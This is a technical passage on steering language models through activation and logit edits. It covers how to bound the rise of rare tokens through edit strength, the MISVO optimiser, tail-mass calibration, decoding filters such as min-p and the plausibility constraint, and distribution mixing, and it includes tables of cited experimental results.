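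| Target tokens (edit at 3 times normal size) | Median gain in rank | Appeared without edit | Appeared with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially ranked 100–1,000 | 517 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Common words, out of context | 17,526 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare tokens | 16,800 | 0% | 0% |
| Words on other topics, out of context | 4,039 | 0% | 0% |

The out-of-context targets did not appear at any of the three sizes. Even for the first group, increasing the edit size stopped helping. Judging from the reported totals, only about two thirds of those targets appeared at 6 times the normal size.

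The figures warrant some caution. Young gives the common words an initial rank of about 17,000 but reports a climb of 17,526 places, which is impossible from that rank. Each row covers 300 trials, but the appearance rates are all exact thirds, which suggests that many trials were nearly identical. The edit also acted on only one part of one layer in a small model.

Low-ranked tokens have almost the same logit as their neighbours, so a small increase in a token's logit moves it past thousands of others. The median gain in log-probability at the first step, across all trials, was 1.27, which multiplies a probability by 3.6. After that gain, a token that started at one in ten million is still below one in a million.

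For a single token like this, sampling would hardly differ from greedy decoding, but the two can differ greatly when many rare tokens rise together. In the earlier example of 50,000 such tokens, greedy decoding would still output the most likely token every time, while sampling from the full distribution would pick one of the 50,000 about half the time. If an edit raised the whole tail by 1.27 logits relative to other tokens, the tail's total probability would rise from 0.031% to 0.11%, and the chance of at least one tail token in a 500-token passage would rise from 14% to 42%. Young's experiment doesn't rule out either case, because it used greedy decoding and followed chosen targets.

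### Optimising an edit under a penalty

Instead of choosing a strength by hand, the editor can let an optimiser weigh the benefit of an edit against its cost. Entesari and colleagues do this with a method they call MISVO, short for Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization. It looks for a separate edit $u_t$ at each position $t$ of the response, just before scoring, and maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \tfrac12 \sum_t u_t^\top \bar F_t\, u_t$$

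The reward comes from any program that can score a finished response. $\bar F_t$ is the Fisher matrix at position $t$, averaged over responses from the unedited model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The method works as follows:

1. Start with all edits at zero, sample a batch of responses and estimate the Fisher matrices from it.
2. Score each response and compare it with the average of the others in the batch.
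3. Change the edits so that tokens from better responses become more likely, minus a correction of $\lambda \bar F_t u_t$ for the penalty.
4. Sample a new batch with the new edits and repeat, keeping the Fisher matrices fixed. At the end, return the best response seen.

Edits of equal length can have different penalties because the penalty is half the variance of the logit changes. In the milk example, "cup" has probability 73.1%, "glass" 26.9% and "Thursday" 0.07%. The edit $(0, 1)$ raises their logits by 2, 1 and 0.6, respectively. This widens the gap between the logits of the two likely words, so the penalty is 0.099. The edit $(-1, 0)$ lowers the logits of both likely words by 2 and raises that of "Thursday" by 2, but its penalty is only 0.005.

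That second edit also shows the penalty's weakness, because its penalty is almost 19 times smaller than the first edit's even though it is more disruptive. It raises the probability of "Thursday" from 0.07% to 3.5%, and its true KL(edited, original) is 0.105, against 0.067 for the first edit.

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on two tasks. In the first, a reward model scored replies to 500 prompts from a collection of human preferences. The second used 120 programming problems, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They compared MISVO with best-of-N, which samples the same number of responses from the unedited model and keeps the best, and with AISP, an earlier way of optimising edits. The table shows the average reward of the best response. For AISP on code, it shows the result from the better of two settings.

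| Task | Model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | LFM2.5-1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Preferences | Gemma-3-4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Preferences | Llama-3-8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Preferences | Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Code | LFM2.5-1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Code | Gemma-3-4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Code | Llama-3-8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

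They report the highest average in six of seven settings, counting the tie with best-of-N in the last row. The preference scores may be too high for both steering methods, because the same reward model guided the edits and scored the results.

In the comparison of edit lengths on 100 prompts described earlier, MISVO reached a reward of 9.60 with a KL(edited, original) of 47.5 per response. A penalty on plain length cut the KL to 0.92 but made the edits useless, since the reward of 8.39 was below the 8.89 of best-of-N. Penalising the KL directly gave a lower reward and a higher KL than MISVO, and the researchers couldn't identify why.

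A KL of 47.5 over at most 512 tokens averages at least 0.09 per token. As calculated earlier, a per-token limit of 0.1 would still let a tail's total probability rise from one in a million to 1.2%. The experiment doesn't show whether that happened, and reporting only the best response from each search would hide any stray tokens in the others.

The method's guarantee covers only small edits. Entesari and colleagues prove that the correction in step 3 differs from the true gradient of the KL by an amount that shrinks with the square of the edits' lengths, so halving all the edits at least halves the relative error in that bound. Long edits make the approximation less accurate because the Fisher matrix is still based on the probabilities from before the edit, and because each edited token changes the contexts that follow. One term of the bound also grows with the square root of the vocabulary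 size, which is about 360 for Llama-3, so the bound is of little use except for very short edits.

### Setting the strength from a limit on tail mass

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The editor first finds the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searches below it for the strength that best expresses the concept while keeping the loss under a set limit. For rare tokens, it is better to limit tail mass than loss. None of the studies above tested the following procedure, but each step uses only quantities the model already provides.

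1. Choose the limit. A tail mass of 0.01% gives a 5% chance of a tail token in 500 tokens. Many models exceed that without any edit, so a limit of twice the unedited tail mass may be more realistic.
2. Run the model on one context without the edit. Save the logits and list the tail tokens, leaving out any that the edit is meant to raise.
3. Multiply $u_1$ by all the token vectors to get every token's rate $M_v$.
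4. Compute the tail mass at a series of increasing strengths, from $\ell_v + s M_v$ and the softmax over the full vocabulary, at the temperature used for sampling. Stop at the first strength that breaks the limit.
5. Bisect between that strength and the last acceptable one: test the midpoint, keep the half in which the limit is crossed, and repeat. Ten rounds narrow the interval about a thousandfold.
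6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for many contexts.

In the three-token example, suppose the rare token's probability may be at most 1%. It is 0.63% at strength 1 and 5.2% at strength 2, so it reaches the limit somewhere between them. Testing strengths of 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.1875 narrows the range to between 1.1875 and 1.25, and further rounds give 1.19. At that strength, the target token has a probability of 92%, close to its peak of 96%.

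The series in step 4 is necessary because tail mass can rise and then fall as the edit gets stronger. Tail mass grows only while the tail's average rate exceeds that of the other tokens, and the other tokens' average rises with the strength of the edit. Bisection over a wide interval could therefore settle on a strength past the peak, which would be safe in the context tested, but tail mass could be high at that same strength in another context.

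The allowed strength varies a lot between contexts. If the rare token in the example starts at one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the same 1% limit allows a strength of 3.46. An editor who wants one fixed strength should choose a value near the lowest one allowed across contexts. If the edit comes just before scoring, the editor can repeat the search at every token, since the rates stay the same and each test needs only a sum over the vocabulary.

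Step 4 changes if the edit is made elsewhere. If the edit comes before the final normalisation, the logits are $c\,(\ell_v + s M_v)$, with $c$ recomputed at each strength. If it comes in an earlier layer, the logits no longer change at fixed rates, and testing each strength requires running the later layers again. The search is then too slow to repeat at every token, so the editor has to calibrate the strength on a sample of contexts and leave some margin.

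If the wanted tokens are still unlikely at the largest allowed strength, the edit needs a better direction, because a stronger edit would exceed the limit.

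## Restricting which tokens can be sampled after an edit

Limiting the strength of an edit keeps the tail's total probability small but rarely brings it to zero. The sampling program can remove some or all of what remains by ruling out tokens before it draws one. Three rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p takes tokens in order of probability until their total reaches $p$.
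- Min-p keeps every token that has at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* and recommended a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. In one of their examples, the next word in a sentence about rainbows should be "light". At a temperature of 3, the probability of "light" drops from 98.3% to 34.4%. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also keeps "water", "a" and "moisture". They report that min-p improves quality and diversity, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the human ratings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found a significant advantage in only 1 of 12 comparisons. Min-p also did no better than the other rules on school mathematics problems when all had the same amount of tuning.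 These results give no general reason to prefer min-p, although the rules treat an enlarged tail very differently.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling rules as solutions to an optimisation problem in which the tokens' scores and the set of permitted tokens are separate inputs. These inputs can come from different predictions. After an edit, the program can use the unedited distribution to choose the permitted tokens, then sample from those tokens using the edited distribution.

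### Filtering by the edited or the unedited distribution

In the earlier example, the edit raises the combined probability of 50,000 rare tokens to 52%, or about 0.001% each. Suppose the other 48% belongs to likelier tokens. Top-p sampling at 0.9 includes those first, then adds about 40,000 rare tokens to cover the remaining 42%. After rescaling, the rare tokens still have 47% of the probability.

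Min-p at 0.1 removes all the rare tokens, because the top token has a probability of 29% and the threshold is therefore 2.9%. Top-k with $k = 50$ removes nearly all of them, but it always keeps 50 tokens. If only ten tokens are more likely than the rare ones, it keeps forty rare tokens. Their combined probability is about 0.09%, so a 500-token passage has a 35% chance of containing at least one.

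None of these filters helps if a rare token has become the most probable, because any filter on the edited distribution keeps the most probable token. At $k = 4$ in the three-token example, the rare token has a probability of 75% and the target 25%. Filtering with top-p at 0.7 would make things worse by leaving the rare token as the only choice.

Filtering on the unedited distribution removes the rare token. Before the edit, the favourite had 90%, the target 9.99% and the rare token 0.01%, so the min-p rule with a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 9%. Only the favourite and, narrowly, the target pass, however strong the edit is. The program then samples from the edited probabilities of those two tokens, which give the target almost 100%. The filter would also remove all 50,000 tokens in the first example, since each started at one in a billion.

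### The plausibility constraint

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of filter widely known. It proposed generating better text by favoring tokens to which a large model assigns a much higher probability than a small model does. Each token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

That score can be high for a token that both models consider nearly impossible. In one of their examples, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of three in a billion under the large model and less than one in ten trillion under the small one. It scored 10.6, the highest of any token and well above the correct continuation, "1961". They therefore allow only tokens with at least a tenth of the large model's top probability, and call this the adaptive plausibility constraint. This is the min-p rule applied to the large model's distribution, while the score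 ranks the tokens that remain.

With GPT-2 XL as the large model, removing the constraint raised perplexity from 17.77 to about 200,000. MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Lexical diversity rose to the maximum of 1.0, which is consistent with a stream of unrelated tokens and rules out a repetitive loop. This is direct evidence that filtering by an unaltered distribution can stop improbable tokens from dominating the output. It is an extreme case, however, because the contrastive score ignores a token's original probability, whereas an edit multiplies it.

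Researchers still use the constraint, mostly with models that describe images or video. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) gives zero probability to every token outside the original distribution's permitted set. *LoopCD* (2026) uses the same threshold of 0.1 for text models that apply one block of layers repeatedly.

A filter can also make a useless edit look effective. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta et al., 2026) tested this on image captions by applying the filter to ordinary sampling, without contrastive decoding. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the filter lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the image from 31.2% to 23.5%. Two contrastive methods that included the same filter lowered it only to 28.8% and 29.6%, and greedy decoding lowered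 it to 22.8%. The filter seems to help mainly by bringing sampling closer to greedy decoding.

The contrast can still be useful. *CONCOR* (2026) measured the changes in logits before any filtering, using multiple-choice questions about images. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, three of four contrastive methods favoured the correct answer on 75–98% of questions. Anyone who combines an edit with a filter should therefore also test the filter alone to see how much the edit contributes.

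### What the filter costs

The main drawback is that the filter also blocks wanted tokens if the unedited model gave them a low probability. A threshold of 0.1 permits only tokens within 2.3 logits of the unedited model's most likely token, so the edit can only change the relative probabilities of those tokens. In the earlier verb example, "maintain" had a probability of 99% before the edit and "maintains" had 0.01%. The filter would block "maintains", so the edit would fail completely.

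Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 would be low enough to permit "maintains", but it would also permit every unwanted token that is at least as probable. If the editor can list the wanted tokens, adding them to the permitted set by hand is simpler. The editor can't list them when the edit is towards a broad trait such as honesty, because the useful words differ from sentence to sentence.

The filter also needs the unedited logits. Getting them takes little extra compute if the edit is a fixed vector added after the final normalisation. The amount the vector adds to each logit is already known, so the program can subtract it from the edited logits. If the edit comes just before the normalisation, the program has to normalise and score the unedited state as well. In a control experiment, *LoopCD* similarly adds noise to the final hidden state and scores the result with the same token vectors.

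Filtering takes more compute when the edit is in an earlier layer, because the program must run the unedited model alongside the edited one on the same text, with its own stored states for the earlier tokens. *MACD* (2026), a contrastive method for video, reports that its second set of scores takes one extra run of the model per token.

It is safer to choose the permitted tokens before applying the temperature, as Bendre and colleagues do. A temperature of 2 raises a token from a hundredth of the top token's probability to a tenth of it, which would let the token pass a relative threshold of 0.1.

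### Changing scores only among plausible tokens

A method can also leave the scores of improbable tokens unchanged instead of removing those tokens. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this with SWAI, which changes the logits rather than the hidden state. SWAI first rates how typical each token is of a target style by comparing token counts in texts with and without that style. At each step, it takes the 100 tokens with the highest original logits and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 most typical ones, leaving all other logits unchanged.

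This limits the damage in two ways. First, tokens outside the top 100 can only lose probability. If the 50 favoured tokens have a total probability of $S$, every other token's probability is divided by $1 + S(e^{1.5} - 1)$, which is more than 1. Second, a rare token can get into the top 100 when the model is very confident, but its odds are multiplied by at most $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. An edit to the hidden state has no such ceiling, so a filter alone doesn't limit how much the edit can raise the odds of a rare token that passes it.

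An and colleagues used SWAI to rewrite news articles at one of three reading levels with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged that 84.5% of the texts had the intended level, compared with 37.1% when they only asked for it in the prompt. Prompting is a weak baseline here because the model was not instruction-tuned. Still, three human annotators recognised the intended level in 63–78% of SWAI's texts, depending on the level, where guessing would give 33%. The choice of favoured tokens mattered, since accuracy on elementary texts fell from 91.7% to 9.5% when the researchers used the ratings for a different reading level.

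The general idea predates contrastive decoding. According to An and colleagues, DExperts, a 2021 method that steers with two auxiliary models, already restricted its changes to tokens that passed the base model's own filter. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version that drops everything outside the unedited model's top $k$ tokens and reweights the rest by the estimated chance that the finished text will have the desired trait. The paper reports success rates above 95% with no loss of quality.

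### Mixing the two distributions

A softer option is to mix the edited distribution $p'$ with the unedited one $p$. An arithmetic mixture averages the probabilities, and a geometric mixture averages their logarithms and then rescales:

$$p^{\text{arith}}_v = (1-\lambda)\,p_v + \lambda\,p'_v, \qquad p^{\text{geo}}_v \propto p_v^{\,1-\gamma}\,(p'_v)^{\gamma}$$

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) uses the geometric mixture with $\gamma$ between 0.8 and 0.95 to keep steered text close to what the unedited model would write.

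If the edit acts on the final state and the normalisation's divisor stays fixed, the geometric mixture adds nothing new. By the multiplication rule, $p'_v$ is proportional to $p_v\,e^{w_v\cdot u}$, so

$$p_v^{\,1-\gamma}\,(p'_v)^{\gamma} \;\propto\; p_v\,e^{\gamma\, w_v\cdot u}$$

which is exactly the result of the shorter edit $\gamma u$. Choosing $\gamma$ is then the same as choosing the strength, and running both versions of the prediction wastes effort. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the edit is simply 10% weaker.

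Weakening the edit never gives the same result as an arithmetic mixture. The table shows the weakened edit and the mixture for the three-token example at $k = 4$, with equal weights.

| Distribution | Favourite | Target | Rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| Edited | under 0.01% | 25.1% | 74.9% |
| Geometric mixture (same as $k = 2$) | 0.3% | 94.5% | 5.2% |
| Arithmetic mixture | 45.0% | 17.5% | 37.5% |

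Sampling from the arithmetic mixture is equivalent to flipping a coin at each token to decide which distribution to draw from, so it keeps half of the rare token's probability, while the geometric mixture gives the target more probability than either distribution did. For the group of 50,000 rare tokens, an equal arithmetic mixture cuts their share from 52% to 26%. An equal geometric mixture halves their rise from 10 logits to 5, which cuts their share to 0.74%. To reach 0.74%, the arithmetic mixture would have to use the edited distribution for only 1.4% of tokens. However, the arithmetic mixture guarantees every token at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, which protects the likely tokens from a strong edit.

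The equivalence is not exact if the normalisation recomputes its divisor. If the edit shrinks all logits by a tenth ($c = 0.9$) and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the geometric mixture is the same as applying the edit at 78% strength with the old divisor, then narrowing all gaps between logits by 8%. The equivalence also fails for edits in earlier layers, including the one in *Plug and Play Language Models*, because the later layers don't respond in proportion to the edit.

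Tests outside steering don't settle whether it is better to average probabilities or combine their logarithms. *Simple Fusion* (2018), which *Plug and Play Language Models* follows, found that averaging worked less well in machine translation. *The COUNT* (2026) tried both ways of adding phrase counts to a model's predictions, and neither worked as well as its main method.

### Damage that filtering leaves in place

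Filters rescale all permitted tokens by the same factor, so they don't correct the odds among those tokens. If an edit towards "maintains" has made "to" too likely and the filter permits "to", then "to" stays too likely compared with "maintains". In *CONCOR*'s multiple-choice test, where stray tokens probably matter little, one contrastive method corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct answers wrong. Tripling the method's strength lowered its accuracy from 81.5% to 77.2%. SWAI has the same weakness. It adds only to the scores of plausible tokens, but its accuracy still fell when An and colleagues raised the added amount from 1.5 to 2.0 or 2.5.

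Filters also leave the edited states in place. When an edit acts in an earlier layer, the layers above it store information that reflects the edit, and the model uses this information to predict later tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues warn that the deviation can build up from token to token. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 27.2 with steering at a fifth of the tokens and 48.6 with steering at all of them. These figures don't separate the effect of the stored states from that of the words already written. An edit to the final hidden state doesn't change the stored information, because later predictions don't use that state.

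Words already generated can still cause errors later. *CONCOR* had the unaltered LLaVA-1.5-7B continue image descriptions that began under contrastive decoding. Its rate of false object mentions was 22.5–23.3%, compared with 21.3% when it continued its own text. The increase is small, but earlier words also affect the filter, because the unedited model's probabilities depend on the text so far. After an odd token gets through once, the unedited model may give it a high enough probability that the filter permits it again.
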